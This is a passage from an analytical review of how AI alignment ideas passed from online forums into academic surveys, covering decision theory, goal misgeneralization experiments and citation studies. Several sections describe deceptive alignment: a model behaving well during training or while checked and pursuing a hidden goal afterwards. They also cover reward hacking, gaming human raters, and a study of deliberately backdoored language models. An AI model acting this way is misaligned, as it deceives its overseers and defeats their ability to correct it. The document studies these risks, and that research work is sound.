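It therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and both boxes together always contain $1,000 more than the closed box alone. People who follow it will usually leave with $1,000.

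The standard problem for evidential decision theory involves an imaginary gene that causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is harmless in this story, so someone who enjoys it has no reason to stop. But smokers are more likely to have the gene, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend giving up smoking just to avoid evidence of having it.

Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses the answer from its decision procedure that would lead to the best results, given everything that depends on that procedure. The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the prediction depends on its decision procedure, and smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the gene does not. If both choices are right, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory beats its two main rivals.

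Philosophers had been arguing since the 1960s about whether the 2018 review's "known weaknesses" of causal and evidential decision theory are mistakes. Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophy in 1969. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that taking both boxes is rational and that the predictor simply rewards irrational people. David Lewis discussed the reply that people who take one box end up richer in a 1981 paper called "Why Ain'cha Rich?", and James Joyce worked out causal decision theory in detail in a 1999 book. Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory in 1982, arguing that it gives the right advice about smoking. A person who notices a craving already has the evidence about the gene, so lighting a cigarette adds none. Arif Ahmed published a book defending evidential decision theory in 2014. The 2018 review cites none of these philosophers. In a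 2009 survey of professional philosophers, 31% favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one, so a newcomer who took the "known weaknesses" for agreed mistakes would have been misled. The review puts "wrong" in quotation marks, which suggests that Everitt and colleagues knew this, but a computer scientist reading quickly could miss the hint.

The philosopher William MacAskill published one of the best-known objections to functional decision theory in a 2019 LessWrong post, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, a person must take one of two open boxes. The right box costs $100 and the left box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that the person would take the right one. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note that she predicted "right", so the person knows the bomb is there. Functional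 decision theory recommends taking the left box and burning to death. An agent whose procedure picks the left box meets the bomb only if the predictor makes a mistake, while one whose procedure picks the right box always loses $100. By that calculation, the left box is better unless the agent would pay more than 10²⁶ dollars to avoid dying.

Defenders of the theory can reply that almost nobody who follows it will ever see the bomb. But MacAskill asks the reader to imagine someone who does, and the reply isn't much comfort to that person. The two sides disagree about whether an action is rational because it follows from a good general policy. David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that it is, at least for keeping agreements, and Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. These works would probably have been more useful to a newcomer than the claim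 that one theory had no known weaknesses.

That claim was also premature. The preprint was about seven months old when the review appeared, and few philosophers had had time to look for weaknesses. The philosopher who refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares also complained about how they placed it in the existing literature. The review did not correct this problem.

The coverage of logical uncertainty is a little better. Everitt and colleagues explain that ordinary probability theory assumes an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so the theory can't be used to decide how to bet on the 50th digit of π before calculating it. They cite a 2004 paper by the philosopher Haim Gaifman alongside MIRI's work on the problem, so a philosopher can see how the alignment community's question relates to an older one.

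### Better links to economics

The review's paragraph on economics is about as short as the one on decision theory, but it connects alignment to the academic literature much better. Everitt and colleagues describe alignment as an instance of Goodhart's law and cite the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper, along with a recent attempt to classify the ways a measure can fail. They also describe alignment as a principal-agent problem. Economists use this term when one person acts on behalf of another but has different interests and often knows things the other doesn't, as when a homeowner hires a builder. Here the review cites a paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield.

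Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to an incomplete contract. No contract lists everything the parties expect of each other, and courts and social norms fill many of the gaps. A builder who follows the plans exactly but blocks the neighbour's drive has broken an obligation that nobody wrote down. A robot has no such obligations unless somebody builds them in. The comparison gives economists a reason to be interested in alignment and gives AI researchers the right terms to look up. The decision theory paragraph doesn't give philosophers a reason to be interested, or give AI researchers the philosophical terms they would need.

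The connection still depends heavily on one paper. The 2018 review cites none of the classic work on principal-agent theory, such as Bengt Holmström's 1979 paper on paying people whose effort the employer can't observe. The 2016 paper comes close to the same idea in a footnote, where Amodei and colleagues write that when an AI system delegates work to other systems, they may not serve its real goals, just as it may not serve those of its human user. They call this an intriguing analogy but don't mention that economists already called it the principal-agent problem.

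ARCHES focuses on delegation, so it is harder to explain why it has so few economic sources on this point. Critch and Krueger don't cite Holmström's paper or the other classics either. The closest source they cite is a 1973 paper by Theodore Groves on incentives in teams.

The 2016 paper did better where an economic method solved a specific machine learning problem. For distributional shift, it recommends "partially specified" models, which make assumptions about some features of the data and none about the rest. Econometricians had worked on these since the 1940s because they rarely know enough about an economy to describe it completely. In the simplest case, a model predicts an outcome from some inputs and assumes only that its errors average zero whatever the inputs are. It can then remain the best predictor even if the mix of inputs changes. Amodei and colleagues say that machine learning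 researchers had barely developed these methods, so this part of the paper gave them something useful from another academic field without drawing on forum posts.

### The ethics gap

All three surveys cite much less research on AI ethics, in the sense of harm to people whom AI systems already affect. The 2016 paper cites six works on fairness but doesn't discuss them. The 2018 review cites no research on fairness. The closest it comes is an IBM blog post about bias, cited only as an example of a company publicizing its policies.

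The longer version of the review by Everitt and colleagues has a substantial passage on which moral theory an AGI should follow, with suggestions from virtue ethics, game theory and evolutionary psychology. One proposal is to keep the system unsure which theory is right, so that it avoids anything a plausible theory would condemn as extremely bad. The passage is about what a future machine should value. It does not mention the work of fairness researchers, who more often ask which people a present machine treats badly and who is responsible.

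Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied the relation between the two fields on a much larger scale. They collected 1,770 ethics papers from the two main conferences on the subject, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 safety organizations, and individual researchers. They grouped the papers by computer, using titles and abstracts, then coded the risks and remedies by hand. Ethics researchers mostly worked on injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety researchers tried to anticipate risks from more capable systems. But both groups were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

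Two of these shared concerns were already in the 2018 review. It has a subsection on understanding what neural networks have learned, which cites only technical work, and a long section on public policy, which mentions the European Union's new rules on transparency in automated decisions. Everitt and colleagues don't connect the rules to the technical work, although a bank that has to explain why its system refused someone a loan needs both. Connecting them would have given ethics researchers and lawyers an obvious reason to read the rest of the review.

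The overlap may be smaller than the shared words suggest. "Transparency" can mean that a company tells people how it uses their data, or that an engineer can see what happens inside a network, and progress on one need not help with the other. The study also covers little forum literature, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, which usually lack the necessary metadata. They took their ethics papers from only two conferences, so they missed most work in law and philosophy journals.

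Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe four ways the two communities deal with their disagreements. Some people attack the other side, and some avoid the subject. Others share conferences and committees but divide the work so neatly that they never discuss how the parts fit together. The fourth way, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend, is to map disagreements openly and work together on shared problems. They warn that dividing the work encourages each side to rediscover the other's ideas without citing them. This repeats the complaint about reinvention, but between two groups that both study the dangers of AI.

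In the 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues expect a "fruitful intersection" between research on fairness and their own, but leave it to others to find. Critch and Krueger go further, arguing that fairness, accountability and transparency are not usually safety problems now but could become so once AI systems have enough influence over the world, just as a badly governed institution can endanger the public. Critch's later ranking of research areas, which scored fairness well above preference learning, built on a similar view. But even ARCHES, which argues for the connection at length, cites only three papers and the web page of a 2014 workshop for fairness research.

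### Space, scope and date

There are reasonable excuses for some of the gaps in all three surveys. Limited space is the weakest excuse, except for the nine-page conference version of the 2018 review. In the longer version, 42 of the 210 references are to policy documents, news stories, company pages and similar items, including a computer game about making paperclips. Replacing three of the news stories with Nozick, Lewis and Joyce would have taken no extra space. ARCHES had plenty of room, and the 2016 paper was a preprint whose authors could choose its length.

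A better defence of these omissions is that the topics were out of scope. The 2016 paper is about accidents, and readers who wanted a survey of fairness could find one elsewhere. Critch and Krueger say they neglected many social issues to keep their report focused, and that this doesn't reflect how important those issues are. Scope doesn't explain what the 2018 review leaves out on decision theory, because Everitt and colleagues gave the subject its own heading and recommended a particular theory. It partly explains the omission of fairness, because their subject was machines that did not yet exist. But they covered the legal, economic and political consequences of AGI, which would seem to include unequal treatment.

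The surveys' dates fully explain some omissions. No survey could cite MacAskill's objection before he published it. The two conferences that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used both started in 2018, so Amodei and colleagues could not have consulted either in 2016. Everitt and colleagues cited four papers from the first meeting of one of them, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, covering corrigibility, arms races, regulation and moral machines. But fairness research was not new by then. The 2016 paper cites six works on the subject, the earliest from 2008, and Everitt and colleagues had that paper when they drew their map of the field.

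## Surveys that restate alignment ideas for deep learning researchers

The first three surveys mostly illustrate risks with imagined machines, such as an office-cleaning robot or a paperclip maker. By 2021 there were real systems to discuss. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do arithmetic once it was large enough, although nobody had trained it specifically for that. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses it as an example of how developers may not know what their own models can do.

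In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) tried to base the older argument for catastrophic risk on findings about neural networks. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is a survey of the whole field led from Peking University. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published a research agenda and helped launch the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research with its own agenda.

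### Four documents and their readers

| Document | Main readers | Organizing scheme | Forum ideas carried over | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Machine learning researchers | Four problems | Deceptive agents, power-seeking, side effects | Earlier experiments, accidents in other industries |
| Ngo and colleagues | Deep learning researchers who doubt the older arguments | Three properties that training might produce | Situational awareness, deceptive alignment, power-seeking | Earlier experiments, two small tests of GPT-4 |
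| Ji and colleagues | Beginners and researchers | Four aims, four areas of work | Most of the main ones, including corrigibility | A very large literature, opinion surveys |
| The Alignment Project | Researchers in other fields who might apply for money | Academic fields | Scalable oversight, debate | Gaps in existing safety proposals |

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" has four authors, two of whom, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also helped write *Concrete Problems*. The paper divides research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness means withstanding attacks and rare events, such as a stop sign that a car should ignore because a traffic officer is holding it upside down. Monitoring means noticing when a model fails or has hidden abilities. Alignment concerns a system's objectives. Systemic safety uses machine learning to improve a system's surroundings,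 for example by finding security flaws in ordinary software.

The paper argues for urgency with an example from ordinary engineering, the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing took shortcuts on the plane to keep up with competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. A machine learning researcher could read the whole paper without noticing that an alignment community exists. None of its 210 references is a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and it doesn't cite Bostrom's book on superintelligence, which all three earlier surveys cite.

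The paper still includes some of that community's ideas. One is that a capable system might behave well only while people are checking. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce this with simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when monitored, and with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. They suggest that researchers hide a bad behaviour in a model and see whether their detection tools find it.

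Ngo and colleagues are more open about where their ideas came from. They complain that most earlier arguments about misaligned AI used abstract concepts from classical AI, and that those about deep learning were very informal and barely engaged with the research. Their examples of these informal arguments include an earlier report by Richard Ngo. They then assume that developers will build AGI by training a network to predict data and then fine-tuning it on people's judgements of its behaviour, and ask what could go wrong.

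Their argument has three steps. First, people reward behaviour that looks good to them. In one experiment, a simulated claw trained to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. A system that knows how people are training it could cheat only where they won't notice. Ngo and colleagues call this knowledge "situational awareness", a term they take from an Alignment Forum post by Ajeya Cotra. Second, a system may learn goals that were correlated with reward in training but aren't what its developers wanted. Third, many goals are easier to reach with more money, influence and freedom from interference, so such a system might seek power.

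They also use an idea from Arbital called the "nearest unblocked strategy". Suppose a system has learned both to make money and to be honest, but its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. If it can think of enough ways to make money, some of the best will probably be honest by its standard but not by ours.

Ji and colleagues aimed for a survey that was comprehensive and friendly to beginners, and they keep a website with tutorials, papers and blog posts. They give alignment four aims: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality, or RICE. They describe alignment work as a cycle. "Forward" alignment trains a system, using human feedback and methods for coping with unfamiliar conditions. "Backward" alignment tests and governs the system, and the results change what the next round of training should achieve. This cycle fits how companies build language models, which they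 test and retrain many times. The four aims are less useful for deciding what to work on, because the survey's main table lists every form of governance as a primary means to all four.

The UK AI Security Institute's agenda is for people who may never have worked on AI safety. The institute planned to sketch safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and look for the steps that nobody can yet support. It expected many of these gaps could become well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science, whose researchers could then work on them without first learning all of AI safety.

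The Alignment Project's government-backed agenda for academics lists research areas by academic field, including information theory. Its organizers say they deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates, but they acknowledge that the first version covers scalable oversight and debate in much more detail than other topics. They also posted the agenda on the forum LessWrong.

The Alignment Project offers research grants, which none of the earlier surveys did. Its first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each, with a maximum of £1 million. Its advisers include the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A grant gives a cryptographer a much stronger reason to try an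 alignment problem than a reading list does, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the researchers who take part were persuaded by the agenda.

### Two small tests of GPT-4

Most of the evidence in these documents comes from other people's experiments. Ngo and colleagues added two of their own in 2023, using GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They first asked it two-option multiple-choice questions about systems like itself, and it got 85% right. Some of the questions were very easy, such as whether Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, or Frank Sinatra was more relevant to its development. The score shows that GPT-4 knew a good deal about language models. It would need such knowledge to cheat on its training, but would also need much more than that.

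In the second test, Ngo and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could tell that its training was over. They showed it the openings of ten CNN articles, some from 2020 and some from 2023, and asked whether each could have been in its training data. It got all ten right, which would happen by chance once in 1,024 tries. When they removed all information about dates, it got six right and one wrong, and gave three ambiguous answers. In one case, it inferred that a person in the article had held a different job before GPT-4's training data ended. Ngo and colleagues point out that OpenAI may have given the model its training cutoff date in instructions that users can't see.

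Distinguishing old news from new is also easier than distinguishing a test from real use. The tests work best as illustrations. Ngo and colleagues say many of their concepts remain abstract and informal, but they defend writing about them because new abilities can appear with little warning, and it may be too late to start once a danger is obvious.

Ji and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. They warn that such answers may depend on how the question was worded.

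### From optimization daemons to goal misgeneralization

The best-documented restatement of alignment ideas from this period began with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, but people mostly want other things, such as rich food and love. Those desires used to go along with having children, but often they no longer do. Training a neural network might similarly produce a system that pursues something other than what its developers selected for.

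*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, calls a trained system a "mesa-optimizer" if it carries out its own search for actions that serve some objective. For example, training a network to get through mazes might produce a set of reflexes, such as turning left at every corner, or it might produce a planner that compares routes to a target. The planner would be a mesa-optimizer, and its target might be the exit sign instead of the exit. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the idea more briefly on Arbital in 2016 under the name "optimization daemons", and other people wrote about it as "inner optimizers" and "subsystem reasoning".

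Hubinger and colleagues separated two problems. A mesa-optimizer might appear when nobody wanted one, and its objective might differ from the one its designers trained it on. They called the second problem inner alignment. They said their work was "still only speculative", since nobody knew whether advanced systems would contain mesa-optimizers.

The experiments came from a group that met through AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting in the field. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on simple video games and then changed the games. Two of their designs came from Alignment Forum posts, one by Matthew Barnett about keys and chests and one by Hubinger about a maze. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022 and cites four Alignment Forum posts, as well as pages on LessWrong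 and Arbital.

### The coin experiment

Their main example uses CoinRun, a game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. Then they put the coin in random places.

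The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its skills carried over to the new levels without its goal. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy, in which the agent kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward.

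The agent might have learned to head for the wall or just to go right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times that it got there. But the agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how well things were going, and the critic gave its highest scores just before the wall. The two parts had learned different wrong goals, so it is hard to say what goal the agent as a whole had.

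To define the failure more exactly, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path. Either the agent was pursuing some goal, or it was following fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. Starting from even odds, the probability that it had a goal is

P(goal | path) = P(path | goal) / [P(path | goal) + P(path | reactions)]

They checked this on made-up paths on a small grid. One set of paths went efficiently to the place where the target used to be. On average, the natural logarithm of such a path's probability was −14.1 if the agent had a goal and −30 if it only reacted, so the goal explanation fits about *e*^15.9, or 8 million, times better. Paths in another set wandered at random until they met a memorized route, and for these the probability that the agent had a goal was only about 7%. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if the agent earns little reward in the new setting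 but the goal explanation still fits better. The calculation is impractical in anything much larger than a grid, so for CoinRun they judged by watching what the agent does.

A sceptic could say that the agent made no mistake, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training and nothing in training indicated which one its designers meant. The ambiguity is clearest in another experiment, where an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, and whether that is an error depends entirely on what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues would largely agree, since they connect their result to earlier work on tasks that training data doesn't fully specify. The objection helps explain the failure, but it doesn't make it less likely, because real tasks are rarely fully specified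 either.

### What the new term kept and dropped

Langosco and colleagues first called the problem "objective robustness failure". They changed the name to "goal misgeneralization" at Rohin Shah's suggestion, partly to avoid confusion with badly chosen rewards. The central point of the older discussion remained, that a system can learn the wrong goal even if its designers reward exactly the right thing. So did the warning that a competent system with a wrong goal may do more harm than an incompetent one.

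A mesa-optimizer has to contain a search process, while goal misgeneralization only requires that a system behave as if it had a goal. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization. Dropping the requirement about what happens inside the network made the idea testable, and it let them present goal misgeneralization as a special case of out-of-distribution generalization, the established study of how models perform on unfamiliar data. *Concrete Problems* had referred to the same field as "distributional shift."

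But the new term left out much of what had worried people on the forums. The agent in CoinRun fails because its surroundings change, whereas a mesa-optimizer might notice that it is in training and hide its goal. Ngo and colleagues bring this possibility back under the name "deceptive alignment". Suppose a system's own goal favours action A on every step, but its trainers reward action B. Training lasts for 1,000 steps, and then people use the system for a million. If the system looks only one step ahead, it takes A, and training changes it until it prefers B. If it plans further ahead, it can take B for 1,000 steps, keep its goal, and then take A for the million steps after training.

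Their argument needs a system that plans, so a purely behavioural definition isn't enough. They set "mesa-optimizer" aside in an endnote because it is hard to say exactly what would count as one, and write about "internally-represented goals" instead. They say a system has such a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether those actions will lead to certain outcomes. This is a reasonable compromise, though it is still much harder to check than behaviour, such as whether an agent picks up a coin.

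Later versions of their paper could cite a direct experiment from 2024, in which a team led by Hubinger trained language models to behave well during training and badly once the date showed that training was over. The bad behaviour often survived safety training. The team had deliberately trained the models to behave this way, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested for testing detection tools. The experiment therefore shows that such behaviour can persist, but not that it would arise by itself.

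Ji and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization and reward hacking as the two main ways for alignment to fail, and give mesa-optimization one short paragraph. They also show that the two failures can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a chatbot gives a detailed but harmful answer. The chatbot's goal has misgeneralized if the people who rated its answers in training would have marked this one down, but it is reward hacking if those raters tended to reward detail and overlook harm.

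### Different words for similar aims

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" mentions the idea behind mesa-optimization twice without using the word. The robustness section describes "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight but picks the wrong destination. The alignment section uses "intrasystem goals", a phrase from a 1977 book about why systems fail, for goals that parts of a system pursue at the expense of the whole. Both passages cite Hubinger and colleagues, but someone searching for "inner alignment" would find neither.

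| Idea | Usual term in alignment writing | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a high reward in an unintended way | Reward hacking | Proxy gaming, specification gaming |
| Competently pursuing the wrong goal | Inner misalignment | Goal misgeneralization, objective robustness failure, competent errors |
| Letting people correct or stop the system | Corrigibility | Controllability |
| Doing what people want | Alignment | Steerability, controllable text generation |

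The terms in each row overlap but don't always mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues use "controllability" to include human oversight during training as well as corrigibility. "Specification gaming" also applies to systems that don't learn from rewards.

Steerability is the term most likely to cause confusion. It usually means how well someone can direct a model's output, such as its tone or subject. Hendrycks and colleagues summarize alignment as "steering ML systems" and suggest that research on steerable text generation could help make chatbots friendly and honest. But a perfectly steerable model would also help a user write malware, which its developers presumably don't want. A steerability researcher may be doing alignment research by one definition and not by another, and may never have come across the forum literature.

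Ji and colleagues say that "alignment" has no universally accepted definition, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) makes the same point in its title.

### Old gaps and newer surveys

The later surveys repaired some of the omissions in the first three, most clearly in safety engineering. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson, whom the earlier surveys missed, and like ARCHES they discuss organizations with good safety records. They also cite Michael Jensen and William Meckling's classic 1976 paper on principal-agent theory, but only to make a point about companies that pursue profit at the public's expense, not to explain how a machine might fail the person it works for. Ji and colleagues mention that connection in one sentence on theoretical research.

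Ji and colleagues include fairness under ethicality in their survey and describe ways to reduce bias before, during and after training. They also cover social choice theory. Hendrycks and colleagues support research on fairness but say it is outside their scope, much as *Concrete Problems* did in 2016.

These surveys cover decision theory less well. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out. Ngo and colleagues give agent foundations one paragraph, which mentions that a real agent may share its world with copies of itself and cites a paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares in *The Journal of Philosophy*. That paper is a better starting point for a philosopher than the preprint cited in the 2018 review, but Ngo and colleagues, like the 2018 review, don't cite Nozick or Lewis. The omission is easier to defend here than in 2018, since these surveys are about training neural networks and don't recommend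 any decision theory.

By 2026, survey writers could assume that alignment was an academic subject. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) refers readers to several general surveys, including the one by Ji and colleagues, and focuses on what game theory can add to the later stages of training a language model. It finds that work on this is scattered across research communities, as alignment work in general was when *Concrete Problems* appeared.

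Critics now know the field's literature well enough to argue with it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites both *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by two prominent sceptics of catastrophic risk, and Ngo and colleagues' paper, which appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examines 94 alignment papers and concludes that the field has paid too little attention to what human values are and whose values an AI system should follow.

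## What citation and publication data show

Later papers have cited *Concrete Problems* thousands of times, far more often than either of the other two surveys. The citation count alone doesn't show that it brought alignment ideas into academic AI research, because researchers who cited it may have built on it, mentioned it in passing, or copied the reference from someone else. The count also doesn't show whether those researchers read or cited any forum literature.

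### Ways of citing a survey

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) cites *Concrete Problems* for two purposes. The background section describes *Concrete Problems* as turning the worries of philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky about superintelligence into a technical agenda, from which work on alignment, control and interpretability emerged. In an appendix, Roytburg and Miller use it to choose keywords for finding safety papers. They drew the keywords from works that consider its five problems, including a textbook, a survey of language model safety and a TED talk.

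The origin story is partly wrong. MIRI published an agenda on "aligning" machine intelligence 18 months before *Concrete Problems* appeared in 2016. That paper has only one question and a few references on transparency, so it is an unlikely source for interpretability research. The story also omits MIRI's agendas and the forum posts that influenced the survey, so someone who learned the history from it would not know to look for them.

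The table sorts six citations of *Concrete Problems*, from five works.

| Citing work | What the citation is for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger | An example of explaining a large risk through smaller ones | Passing mention |
| Roytburg and Miller, background | The step from philosophy to a technical agenda | Origin story |
| Roytburg and Miller, appendix | Choosing sources for search keywords | Real use |
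| Everitt and colleagues | One of nine agendas in a map of the field | Real use |
| Krakovna and colleagues | A starting point for measuring side effects | Real use |
| Raji and Dobbe | Three problems to compare with real accidents | Real use |

The works in this small sample are unusually close to the survey's subject, so the sample almost certainly overstates how often people make real use of the survey. It also can't show what share of the thousands of citations is of each kind.

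Researchers who use a survey in their own work may still never read the forums. Someone who starts working on side effects after reading *Concrete Problems* will probably cite it for the problem and Krakovna and colleagues for a method, and has no particular reason to look up Armstrong's post. A high citation count could therefore mean that the survey has replaced the forum posts for most readers.

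Some academic papers cite forum posts. Roytburg and Miller list 58 references, one of which is an Alignment Forum post about different kinds of misalignment. They give the forum as its author, so a search for the writer's name would miss it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) cites a newcomer's guide from LessWrong and the survey by Ji and colleagues. Neither example shows that a bridging survey prompted the citation of a post.

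People can also cite the forums without help from the surveys. *Understanding AI alignment research*, a 2022 study by Jan Kirchner and four colleagues, cites ten posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the related Effective Altruism Forum, including Critch's ranking of research areas. It has 54 references, none of them to the three surveys. Kirchner and colleagues already knew the forums well enough to download them, so they hardly needed the surveys to find these posts.

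Citations to posts are harder to count than citations to papers. The LessWrong post *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* criticizes both sites for lacking an easy way to cite their posts in academic papers. *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, as its title suggests, describes only partial coverage by a major scholarly index. A post's low citation count may partly reflect incomplete indexing, whereas *Concrete Problems* has had a standard bibliographic entry since the day it appeared.

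A low count would also need to be compared with how often AI researchers cite other outside literatures. Morgan Frank and colleagues provided a baseline in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, using a database of academic papers going back to 1950. They found that early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, whereas modern ones mostly cited mathematics and computer science. If AI researchers seldom cite philosophers who publish in journals, their neglect of philosophical forum posts may have little to do with the forums. This baseline is rough because it covers academic fields, not blogs.

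### Theory on the forum, applied work in preprints

Kirchner and colleagues compared 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum with 707 alignment papers from arXiv, a server where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review. A language model converted the title and abstract of each text into 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorted the texts into five groups, and the team named each group based on its most prolific writers and most common words.

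Theoretical work on the foundations of alignment, human values, and AI governance was mostly on the forum. Applied work was mostly on arXiv, and included how to train systems that act in an environment and how to align "tools" such as language models, which turn an input into an output. The foundations group was the largest of the five, with 988 articles, and a few people wrote a disproportionate share of them.

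The most prolific writers also differed between the two groups. Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, all Berkeley academics, had written the most about systems that act. Stuart Armstrong came fifth in that group but first in foundations, with 154 articles, and was one of the few people prominent in both. He also wrote the only LessWrong post that *Concrete Problems* cites.

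Some of the separation may come from differences in style. Forum posts often have no abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues used the first two to five paragraphs instead. A conversational opening and a formal abstract can look different to a language model even if they discuss the same idea. The number of groups also depended partly on judgement. But the resulting map showed no clear gap between the two sources, which is some evidence that the forum posts and the preprints shared subjects.

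The study is less reliable on growth. It reports a rise from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400 between 2017 and 2022, but the Alignment Forum only opened in 2018, so part of the rise comes from people having a new place to post. The number of arXiv papers appeared to drop sharply after 2019. Kirchner and colleagues suspected they had missed recent papers because they had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020. They trained a classifier to find more, and once these were added, the number of papers grew about as fast as the number of posts.

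Kirchner and colleagues used citations only to find examples of ordinary AI research for training the classifier. They gathered 1,679 other arXiv papers that the alignment papers cited. Given one paper of each kind, the classifier would rate the alignment paper as more alignment-like about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That modest score suggests that many alignment preprints read much like the AI research they cite. Kirchner and colleagues followed citations only between arXiv papers, so they didn't measure how often either group of papers cited the forum.

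### Co-authors in safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller studied a different gap, between AI safety and AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed a paper as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from their safety list, pure ethics if all came from their ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They classed authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers, and studied the 4,564 who had written at least two.

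Roytburg and Miller's main measure was homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Two people were linked if they had written a paper together, and homophily was 83.1%. The figures given for each side together imply that about 47 of every 100 links joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers, and 17 joined one of each. So about 73% of the links involving a safety researcher (47 of 64) were with another safety researcher, and about 68% of those involving an ethics researcher (36 of 53) were with another ethics researcher.

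With the same number of links on each side, random pairing would give a homophily of about 51%. The observed figure is far higher, so chance alone does not explain the separation.

The 83.1% figure probably overstates the divide. The calculation has no category for links to mixed authors, who made up 51% of the people in the network, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left those links out or assigned each mixed author to one side. The mixed group is also hard to interpret, because a single keyword from the other list is enough to move a paper into it. The group can therefore include a safety researcher who once used a term from the fairness literature but does little to connect the two fields.

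Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the two sides depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors. Their better evidence is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five links, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

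None of these figures measures citation practice. Roytburg and Miller chose to measure co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence, and they acknowledge that co-authorship misses influence between people who never work together. The study also begins in 2020 and covers only conference papers, so it can't show whether *Concrete Problems* changed relations between the fields, or how either field treats forum posts.

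### Safety papers at the main conferences

A 2026 LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, tracks AI safety research at the three largest machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers they had accepted since 2019 and classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

| Conference year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
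|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

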